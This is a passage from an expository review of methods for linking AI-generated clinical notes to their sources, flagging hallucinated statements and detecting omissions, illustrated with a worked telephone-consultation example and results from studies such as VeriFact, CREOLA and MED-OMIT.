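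A quotation from a patient's record can also mislead even when it is exact. For N3, a model could quote T5 as "listen to your chest today", leaving out the "can't" just before it. A search for that exact phrase would still find it in the transcript. For N4, the model could quote "INR blood test" and leave out the day that follows. Displaying the whole sentence would fix both problems.

### Extracting facts before writing

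Instead of looking for sources afterwards, a system can collect the facts first and write only from them. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built such a system for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure:

1. Select the most recent discharge summary, admission note, outpatient note and heart ultrasound report from before the admission.
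2. Have GPT-4o go through each note and extract whatever it contains on a fixed list of items, such as medication, past procedures and how well the heart pumps.
3. Group the extracts by item, keeping the type and date of the note that each one came from.
4. Have GPT-4o write the summary from the extracts, point out where notes disagree, and add references to the original notes.

The software has the source of every extract before the model writes the summary. The fixed list also helps with the content. For the phone call, an "examination" item should return nothing, which would make N3 less likely, and an "allergies" item should return the penicillin rash.

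However, GPT-4o generates text in two steps and can make a mistake in either. If it extracted "INR on Monday" from T6, the summary would repeat the wrong day with a correct reference to the call. GPT-4o also generates the references in the final summary. They appear at the bottom and give only the type and date of a note, so a physician who doubts a statement has to open the whole note and search it. Participants in the study asked for references they could hover over instead of scrolling down each time. Verma and colleagues measured how well physicians answered questions about the patients, not whether each reference was right.

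*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* gives a rough idea of how accurate the extraction step can be. A language model filled in research forms from radiation-oncology notes, and 83.8% of its answers in the test set matched the values staff had routinely recorded. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine values were inaccurate, which explains some of the mismatches.

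### Inserting the record's own words

The strictest method lets the model choose sentences but not rewrite them. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025), a model first picks the sentences in a clinical note that bear on a question. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and the software inserts the chosen sentences word for word, each with its number. The link can't point to the wrong place because each statement is copied directly from its source.

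This would remove both hallucinations from the note of the phone call. "Examination" would quote the doctor saying "I can't listen to your chest today", and "Plan" would list the INR test for Friday.

The difficulty shifts to choosing the right sentences. In the 2025 round of the shared task, the system found 57% of the sentences that annotators had marked as essential, but only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential, so a clinician would have to skip a good deal of irrelevant text. The organisers' baseline, a much larger model, had a precision of 72% but found only 22% of the essential sentences, so a clinician reading its answer would miss most of what mattered.

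The template can also introduce errors, as Kovács and colleagues warn. Their own sample answer, for example, opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the record, the last of which describes the surgical wound healing well. The sentences are all genuine, but the opening presents the wound's healing after the operation as a reason for operating. The task also limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had to use a language model to shorten the text, which meant it was no longer verbatim.

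Inserting source text word for word works better for written records than for conversations. If a doctor asks "Any fever?" and the patient answers "No", the answer is useless without the question. A note made up of such exchanges would also be long, and a note is meant to save the reader from going through the raw transcript.

### When the link leads to the right place

A good matcher would link N3 and N4 to T5 and T6, since no other lines are closer. The links help if the doctor reads those lines carefully instead of just spotting the matching words. The same problem occurs outside medicine. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes an experiment by Onweller and colleagues on AI research agents. The agents' links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the factual accuracy of their claims, checked against those pages, was much lower. Linking smaller pieces of text makes a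 mismatch easier to see. If "INR on Monday" has its own link, as it would in Traceable Text, the day is a large part of what the reader compares.

Some statements have no single source. N1 depends on both T1 and T2, but the click-to-inspect tool would show only one of them, because it links each summary sentence to one sentence in one note. Parambath and colleagues chose this design to keep the screen simple, and their participants thought one passage was enough. For "early INR because of doxycycline", even two passages would not be enough, because nobody stated the connection during the call. Arvan and colleagues list among the common matching errors cases where a model cites a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence in the record states.

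Some statements in summaries of long charts are harder to link to a source. "INR stable since March" depends on every result since March, so a link to one normal result is weak evidence for it. "No known allergies" may be something a person wrote in the chart, or it may only mean that the model didn't find an allergy. In the second case no passage can serve as evidence, but a matcher that always returns its best candidate will still return one.

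The source may be wrong. If the transcription software had transcribed "Friday" as "Monday", T6 would have the wrong day too, and the link would appear to confirm N4. A link to the audio recording would help the clinician catch the error. Papers cited as sources can also be wrong. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts commented that AI-written summaries quoted their references accurately but sometimes repeated incorrect information from poor references.

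Copied text in hospital charts can also make an outdated statement look well supported. Suppose a patient stopped taking warfarin last year, but five later notes still list it because each doctor copied the medication list from the one before. "Takes warfarin" would match five recent passages almost perfectly. A reader who opened two or three might mistake them for independent confirmation, even though they all repeat one outdated entry. Showing the date and author of the original entry would make this easier to notice. Physicians in the heart-failure study similarly asked to see who wrote the information, to help them judge how accurate it was.

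The amount of text a link opens also matters. A link to a whole document, as in the heart-failure system, leaves the reader to find the relevant line, and a busy reader may see that a reference exists and not check it. A link that shows only one sentence can leave out necessary context. For example, "Stroke at 62" refers to a relative if it appears under the heading "Family history". The click-to-inspect tool avoids both problems by opening the full note at the relevant sentence.

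### Citations of medical literature

A link to the patient's record should look different from a citation of a medical paper. The record is a fixed set of documents that the software already holds, so the software can at least confirm that a cited passage exists, but a model that cites papers from memory can invent them.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three models by requesting a total of 300 references on intensive care for brain injuries and disease, with web search switched off. Of these, 85 (28.3%) did not exist, and another 80 had errors in details such as the author or year. The share of invented references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4. Three of the invented references had a working identifier, so checking that the identifier works is not enough to confirm that a reference exists.

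Tools that search a database can avoid citing invented papers, but the papers they find may still not support the text. In *MedCite*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer biomedical questions and then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers to support each statement. By the definitions above, recall was 80% and precision 81%, so about one statement in five lacked full support from its cited papers.

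Some statements need both kinds of source. For example, a sentence might need a pharmacology paper to support the claim that doxycycline strengthens the effect of warfarin, and the transcript to show that this doctor ordered the INR for Friday. If both sources appear as identical citation numbers after the sentence, a doctor may take a sound reference on drug interactions as confirmation of the date.

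## Marking unsupported statements and showing the evidence

Referenced hallucination annotation marks a statement as unsupported or contradicted, names the kind of error, and gives the source passage that shows the error, or reports that there is none. In N4, it marks the word "Monday" as wrong and cites T6. A source link only puts T6 next to N4, so the doctor has to notice that the days differ. The doctor needs the reference because the annotation can also be wrong. With only a red underline, the doctor would have to search the transcript to check it.

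Complete annotations for the two hallucinations in the telephone consultation could look like this:

| | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | "Chest clear on auscultation" | "Monday" |
| Verdict | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Kind of error | Invented examination | Altered fact (wrong day) |
| Source passage | T5: "I can't listen to your chest today" | T6: INR blood test on Friday |
| Severity | Major: a colleague may think pneumonia less likely | Major: the patient waits three more days for the test |

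"Major" means that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it, a definition that comes from Asgari and colleagues.

The mark in N4 covers only one word, because marking the whole sentence would cast doubt on the doxycycline too. A reviewer could also call N3 unsupported, because no line contains a chest finding.

When a statement is unsupported rather than contradicted, the annotation has no source passage to quote. If the doctor had never mentioned the chest, the source field for N3 would read "No examination finding in T1 to T6". Anyone can confirm that by reading the six-line transcript. In a hospital chart with hundreds of notes, "nothing found" may only mean that the search missed the right page, so the annotation should list the documents searched.

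### From note to annotation

People and software follow much the same procedure:

1. Split the note into statements small enough to be simply right or wrong. N4 becomes "the doctor started doxycycline" and "the INR test is on Monday".
2. Retrieve the source passages most likely to bear on each statement.
3. Judge whether those passages support the statement, contradict it or don't address it.
4. Record the passage that decided the verdict, or the absence of one.
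5. Grade the harm that the error could do.
6. Settle disagreements between reviewers.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated the first four steps for hospital charts. For each statement in a summary, the system retrieves up to 50 facts from the patient's other notes, and a language model gives a verdict and a reason. In one published example, the summary stated that the patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock", meaning that a breathing tube was inserted because a severe infection was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, the tube was inserted for a procedure, so the verdict was "Not Supported". The patient did have both the tube and the infection, but the summary wrongly linked them, an error that a similarity score would probably have missed.

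Each step can add its own errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then gave their combined findings. The software split this into separate statements, one of which was that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which no heart scan could show. A checker might then flag a statement the summary didn't quite make. Leaving sentences whole avoids this, but then a sentence like N4 gets one verdict even though half of it is right.

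Retrieval affected accuracy more than the other settings Chung and colleagues varied. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 retrieved facts per statement, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. If the software retrieves too few facts to include the passage that supports a true statement, the checker reports that statement as a hallucination.

In the fifth step, Asgari and colleagues regrade the errors that reviewers called major, using the severity of the injury and the number of patients affected. On this second scale, a severe bleed from which one patient soon recovers is "considerable", and a fatal one is "major".

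Research teams settle disagreements between clinicians in different ways. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check each note and a senior clinician resolve any differences. Chung and colleagues took a majority vote of three clinicians and added two more when all three gave different answers.

### Annotation by hand

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early protocol for labelling summaries at the level of single words. It has eleven labels, nine of them for kinds of unsupported fact, such as an unsupported medication, time or procedure. Two sixth-year medical students labelled 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, first separately and then by consensus. This took each of them 70 hours, or about 21 minutes for a summary of a paragraph or two. Such detailed labels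 are useful for building test sets, but no hospital could produce them for every note.

The protocol allowed general advice, such as taking medication as prescribed, but counted any other statement as a hallucination if one section of the hospital record didn't support it. Under this rule, the doctors' own summaries also contained hallucinations. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that most of these are not errors, because doctors often know things that are in other parts of the record or were never recorded.

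The protocol is still in use, now with clinicians as annotators. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues used it in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) to test whether automatic flags help a model correct its own summaries before anyone reads them. A small model's summaries contained 29 hallucinations. Revising them with guidance from the better of two detectors reduced this to 22, while revising them without a detector raised it to 31. Training the model to prefer revised summaries over the originals brought the number down to 15, but all of the improvement was in unsupported statements, and the number of contradictions stayed at eight. The counts are small, but they are a reason to look separately at errors like N4.

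In the largest manual study, Asgari and colleagues built CREOLA, an interface that shows a doctor a transcript and its generated note. The doctor labels hallucinations in the note and omitted sentences in the transcript. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences and found 191 hallucinations, the 1.47% mentioned earlier. Of these, 84 (44%) were major. Fabrications made up 43% of all hallucinations, and negations, which contradict what someone said in the consultation, made up 30%. Only 16.7% of omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations 286 to 84.

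All seven authors list Tortus AI, a London company, as an affiliation, and their initial prompts came from its product. The authors therefore had an interest in low error rates, although they published the prompts and the results of failed experiments.

The 1.47% also pools 450 notes from 18 experiments on the same 25 consultations, so it is not the error rate of any single tool. All but one of the listed approaches used GPT-4 to write the notes. One experiment, which had GPT-4 extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. A structured prompt without the extraction step had produced 4 major and 5 minor ones. Extracting facts first makes it easier to link a statement to its source, but in this case it made the notes much worse.

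### VeriFact against clinicians

Software can check far more text than fifty doctors can. Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by the original doctor and one by a language model. Twenty-five clinicians judged 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each one. This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) revised the number of statements to 13,070 for the final data set in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*.

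VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences in the language model's summaries. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final version of the study, published in *NEJM AI*, raised this to 93.2%. The highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%, and the preprint suggests on this basis that VeriFact is better at fact-checking than the average clinician.

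The comparison doesn't show that the checker is better than a clinician, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's judgement. Suppose each clinician matches the consensus 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two such clinicians will agree only about 88% of the time, since $0.94 \times 0.94 \approx 0.88$. The results therefore fit a checker that is about as good as one clinician, which is still impressive because the software doesn't take up the clinicians' 2.4 minutes.

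High overall agreement is also little evidence of agreement on the statements that matter most, because most statements in the generated summaries were supported and clinicians tend to agree on those. Where at least one clinician had chosen "Not Supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. When one of three reviewers dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement this close to a third suggests that all three rarely called the same statement unsupported.

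VeriFact was also poor at separating "Not Supported", which covers contradicted and partly supported statements, from "Not Addressed", which covers statements about things the chart doesn't mention. For whole sentences from generated summaries, the configuration that Chung and colleagues examined in detail never used "Not Addressed". The distinction matters to doctors because a contradiction needs correcting, whereas something the chart doesn't mention may be new information that belongs in the note.

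It is better to run a checker such as VeriFact before the clinician edits the draft. VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of small statements from generated summaries. Agreement was 79.2% for doctor-written summaries, which drew on conversations and notes missing from the data, even with the two negative labels merged. VeriFact treats every chart entry as true, even one that a newer note has corrected.

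### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, used language models to check the output of three commercial scribes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and got 565 notes, with two notes per consultation from one product. No real patients took part. The checking had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
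2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript for every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defend the note at all.
3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which the two disagreed.

This left 618 verified errors, each with quotations from the transcript as evidence. These include repeats, because several searches could find the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there are about 265 distinct errors. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified error. Finding and verifying the errors cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note.

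Some of these errors closely resemble N3. In ten consultations without a physical examination, two of the products wrote up the patient's account as examination findings. During one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Another patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

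Some of the errors would be rarer in a hospital. The products had no access to a patient record, so they invented names, sexes and dates that an integrated system could fill in. Excluding these errors, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the panel had verified. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, the clinicians also judged all 13 panel-rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine errors, so they turned down only one of 46 items in total. This could mean that nearly all the candidates were real errors, or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

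### Strict and lenient reviewers

To test how much the instructions mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes. The new instructions told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor. The model and the evidence stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
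|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A lenient reviewer is lenient towards the candidate, and therefore stricter about the note. Changing the instructions raised the share of candidates upheld by almost 70 percentage points, while adding the second model and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 raised it by one point. The lenient reviewer upheld everything the panel had upheld, plus 889 more candidates.

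The strict panel and the lenient reviewer differed most on errors of judgement. For text under the wrong heading, the panel upheld 4.3% of candidate errors and the reviewer upheld 88.5%. It is easy to argue that a misplaced sentence doesn't make the note wrong, but the sentence clearly needs moving if the question is whether to tidy the note before signing. Across the whole census, the panel upheld wrong doses and measurements most often (32.2%), because these can be checked against a number in the transcript.

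Neither percentage is the true error rate, and human reviewers can't readily supply one. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital comparing two products therefore has to use the same instructions and the same checking model for both. It can conclude very little from a vendor's error rate without the instructions used to produce it.

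### Does a reasonable inference count as support?

A related dispute concerns statements that nobody made but a clinician might infer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. Under the first, every claim not explicit in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and the model flagged 35.2% of claims. Under the second, the model accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and had access to medical reference data. It flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so benefits from the lower figure.

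The paper is plainly right about part of the difference. Under the literal rules, the model flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had called it by its brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had talked about vomiting. Doctors are unlikely to want these flags. The paper also argues that writing a note requires interpretation, because the clinician turns the patient's account into a diagnosis and a plan. If developers train models to avoid everything the literal rules penalise, the notes may become less useful.

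The inferences are harder to accept. In the paper's worked example, a patient has stomach pain and takes ibuprofen daily. The doctor orders tests and never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease, which the second set of rules allows. These rules also allow "Alert, in no acute distress", supposedly because the vital signs were normal, although the printed transcript contains none. They allow a possible specialist referral that the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines recommend one if the symptoms persist.

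The printed note contains two more doubtful statements that the paper doesn't discuss. It suggests an endoscopy, which nobody had mentioned and which the paper's rules should therefore reject. It also changes "smoked for about fifteen years" to a "15 pack-year history", which assumes a pack of cigarettes a day. The paper gives two examples of fabrications that both sets of rules catch, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note. The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% isn't conclusive either, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims.

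N3 shows the danger of accepting standard summary phrases. "Chest clear" is a standard phrase for a patient with a cough and no fever. The second set of rules would still reject it in the telephone consultation, because T5 contradicts it. But if the doctor had never mentioned the chest, a checker that accepts such phrases might let the invented examination through.

Fox and colleagues take no side, treating any error rate as a product of both the notes and the rules for checking them. That works for publishing statistics, but a display has to either mark a sentence or leave it unmarked. It would be sensible to distinguish conclusions from events. A reader can judge from the recorded symptoms whether "likely peptic ulcer" is reasonable, so a display could label it "inferred" and link to those symptoms. Medical knowledge can't establish whether a doctor listened to a chest, gave advice or proposed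 a referral, so such statements should require a supporting passage in the source record or the clinician's confirmation.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported sentences that it leaves alone. Suppose these are 80% and 95%, and the notes have the 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues measured. A thousand sentences then contain about 15 hallucinations and 985 supported sentences:

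$$0.80 \times 14.7 \approx 12 \text{ true flags} \qquad 0.05 \times 985.3 \approx 49 \text{ false flags}$$

Only 12 of the 61 flags, or 19%, point to a real hallucination, and the checker misses three others. In general, if a share $p$ of the sentences are hallucinations,

$$\text{share of flags that are true} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

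The same checker looks much better on worse text. This table applies it to the error rates from three studies, although they count different units and use different definitions:

| Text checked | Share unsupported | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes in CREOLA | 1.47% | 12 | 49 | 19% |
| Epic's chart summaries | 11.79% | 94 | 44 | 68% |
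| ClinTrace's test summaries, medical model | 38.3% | 306 | 31 | 91% |

A checker that performs well on a test set full of errors can be a nuisance in a clinic whose scribe makes few errors. Overall agreement with doctors doesn't reveal this problem, since a checker that never flagged anything would agree with them on 98.5% of the sentences in CREOLA.

The notes in CREOLA averaged 29 sentences. At the rates above, a doctor would see nearly two flags per note, and only about one note in three would have a flag that was right. After a week of this, the doctor might well start dismissing flags unread. (Whether flags help readers in practice is a question for experiments.)

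### Setting the threshold and designing the display

Most checkers calculate a score and flag the sentences beyond some threshold, so a developer can have fewer false alarms in exchange for more misses. With invented but plausible settings for the same 1,000 consultation sentences, the choice might look like this:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
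| 95% | 80% | 14 | 197 | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 3 |
| 60% | 99% | 9 | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, about half of the flags are right, but the checker misses six of the 15 hallucinations. Using one flagging threshold for the whole note is probably a mistake. A wrong dose, an invented allergy or a wrong test date can injure someone, so catching these errors is worth the interruption of a false alarm. The threshold can be much higher for the patient's description of a cough. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan, which is also short enough that a doctor can check several flags in it.

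Better rules for judging support can remove false alarms without missing more errors. For example, a rule that treats Zestril and lisinopril as the same drug stops the checker from flagging the generic name in every note, without a change in threshold. Adding a second checker can also reduce false alarms. If two checkers with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity made independent mistakes and a flag required both of them, there would be about nine true flags and two or three false ones. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

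The display determines how quickly a doctor can dismiss a false alarm. The clinicians in the VeriFact study needed 2.4 minutes per judgement with a long hospital chart to search. If a flag on "Monday" opens T6 with "Friday" highlighted, the doctor can decide in a few seconds. The doctor can dismiss a mistaken flag on "lisinopril" just as quickly if it shows the patient saying "Zestril". Contradictions can have a prominent mark because the doctor has a passage to compare. "No source found" should have a less prominent mark that lists what the software searched, since this verdict is more likely to reflect a failed search or something the doctor knows from elsewhere.

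Unflagged sentences should look like ordinary text. A green tick would imply that someone had confirmed them, but three of the unflagged sentences in every thousand would still be hallucinations. A lower threshold would catch some of those, but no threshold could flag the missing penicillin rash, because the note doesn't mention it.

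## Showing what the text leaves out

Heatmaps explain words that the model wrote, source links start from statements in the note, and flags mark phrases in it, so none of them points to a fact that the note leaves out. A doctor who used all three to check N1 to N4 would read every line of the transcript except T4, where the patient mentions the penicillin rash. To find an omission, the software or the doctor has to start from the source record and check whether each fact appears in the note.

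### How common omissions are

The share of errors that are omissions varies between audits of AI scribes. Fox and colleagues found 23.1% in their census of three commercial scribes and collected the published figures for comparison. Biro and colleagues found 54% for one product and 83% for another, and Anderson and colleagues found 76% in an audit of five platforms. Kernberg and colleagues found 86%, but they gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe.

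The census figure is low largely because its reviewing models were strict, especially about omissions. They upheld 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, since it is easier to show that a fact is invented than that a missing one belonged in the note. One of these models, GPT-5.5, reread 40 of the rejected omissions, including some it had rejected itself. It attributed 17 of the rejections to the missing fact being unimportant, 9 to that kind of note not requiring it, and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. The products matter too, because the same reviewers produced both the 54% and the 83%.

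Omissions make up a larger share of errors when an AI scribe makes fewer fabrication errors, even if it omits just as much. Counting the notes that contain an omission avoids this problem. The census found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

Omissions like the missing rash do occur. The largest group of errors in the census, 111 findings from about 47 distinct errors, concerned allergies and medication lists. In one consultation the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription and no allergy status.

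### Asking a model whether anything is missing

One way to find gaps is to have a language-model judge compare the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well this works. They needed notes with known gaps, but couldn't treat clinicians' notes as complete because all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then made one change at a time. This gave them 293 notes with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one, each paired with its clean version.

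The main measure is how often a judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

A judge that ranks 30% of the pairs correctly, ties on 60% and gets 10% the wrong way round has a $D$ of 0.60, and guessing gives 0.50. The eight judge designs combined three choices:

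| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | $D$, added or altered fact | $D$, missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
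| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The first four designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores in the last column are unsurprising. The last four had one and still scored at most 0.634.

The task is harder in a clinic, where there is no clean version of the note for comparison. On single notes, the design in the last row flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. The yes/no designs that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to detect than altered facts because they give the judge no phrase to compare with the transcript.

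Several remedies made little difference:

- **Wording.** One judge's prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but $D$ only reached 0.556, and the judge flagged 12% of clean notes with either wording.
- **Voting.** Asking eight times instead of once added between 0.01 and 0.05 to $D$.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program rewrote the prompt repeatedly and kept the versions that scored better. None of the gains held up on consultations that the program had not used.

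In these tests, the judges answered without reasoning first. With a large reasoning budget, one judge's $D$ on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but the judge also got better at finding added and altered facts, so the gap between omissions and other errors remained. A Gemini model showed the same gap, although one of its designs caught about a fifth of the notes with omissions while flagging less than 4% of clean notes.

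### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers replaced "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
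3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the telephone consultation, the list might look like this:

| Fact | Source | In the note? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for ten days | T1 | Yes, N1 | Supporting |
| No fever | T2 | Yes, N1 | Critical |
| Takes warfarin | T3 | Yes, N2 | Critical |
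| Penicillin once caused a rash | T4 | No | Critical |
| Doctor could not listen to the chest | T5 | No, and N3 contradicts it | Critical |
| Start doxycycline | T6 | Yes, N4 | Critical |
| INR test on Friday | T6 | Partly, N4 has the wrong day | Critical |

The software would flag the note and name the rash. It would also name the missing chest examination, but only because the doctor mentioned it. If nobody had mentioned the chest, the list would contain no fact about it and N3 would pass. The wrong day counts as a partial match, which doesn't trigger the rule. If the list contained only "INR test ordered", N4 would count as complete. A fact list therefore can't replace a checker for unsupported statements. When the researchers turned the results of the third step into a score for the whole note, $D$ was only 0.661 for added and altered facts.

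Giving a judge the list of facts helps, but getting a separate verdict on each fact helps more. An ordinary judge that received the finished list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.570 to 0.634, while separate verdicts reached 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. In one test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

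Prompt optimisation had also produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one. The prompt worked poorly at first but became useful once the researchers gave the model a large reasoning budget. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but returns only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

### Results on real scribe notes

Fox and colleagues then ran the methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found no error. The table gives the share of notes with an omission that each method flagged, followed by the share of clean notes that it flagged:

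| Method | Constructed notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3%, 6.5% | 29.9%, 9.8% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6%, 2.7% | 51.7%, 22.4% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9%, 6.2% | 85.1%, 44.2% |

Both rates rose because real notes leave out more. The separate steps found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note and 1.1 per constructed note. Flagging 22.4% of the census's 388 notes without a verified error would give 87 flags, alongside 45 on notes with a verified omission, so only about a third of the flags would be on notes with a known omission. Some of the other 87 could still be right, since the census's strict reviewers left many real errors uncounted. In 34 of the 45 correctly flagged notes, the method named the same missing fact as the census, judging by the overlap in wording.

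With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the clean ones. The researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, so these figures are probably slightly better than they would be on new notes. They also designed the method that uses separate steps.

Both fact-list methods do poorly when a note should state a fact twice but states it only once. If the plan said "avoid penicillin" but the allergy section was blank, a check of the whole note would find the allergy, while a prescriber who read only the allergy section would miss it. Of 57 notes constructed with this kind of gap, the method with separate steps caught none and the single-prompt method caught four. Checking each section separately might help, because the remaining mention was nearly always in a different section from the missing one.

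### Which missing facts matter

A good note is meant to leave out most of a conversation. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the constructed omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. A useful display has to rank the missing facts, which is harder than finding them.

An earlier fact-listing method, by Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, ranks them by their effect on the diagnosis. GPT-4 lists the facts in a consultation, finds the ones that the summary omits, and draws up as many as ten possible diagnoses. It then gives each omitted fact a weight $i_f$ of 1 if it is critical to those diagnoses, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. The score for the whole summary is

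$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omitted}} \max\left(i_f, \frac{1}{n_f}\right)$$

where $n_f$ is the number of facts that point to the same underlying mechanism. If a fact is the only evidence of its kind for or against a diagnosis, $n_f$ is 1 and the fact gets full weight, even if the diagnosis is unlikely.

In the paper's example, a woman with heart failure complains of fatigue. The summary omits her low haemoglobin (weight 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1) and two cheeseburgers (0.1). The trip would matter more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease. GPT-4 also gave a weight of 0.1 to the fact that she was not short of breath, which is questionable because she has heart failure.

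Three doctors agreed with 80% of GPT-4's decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89.3% of its importance grades. They saw most of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. Grading facts by their effect on the diagnosis is a bigger problem for the telephone consultation. A penicillin rash doesn't help explain a cough, so it would probably get 0.1, the same grade as the cheeseburgers.

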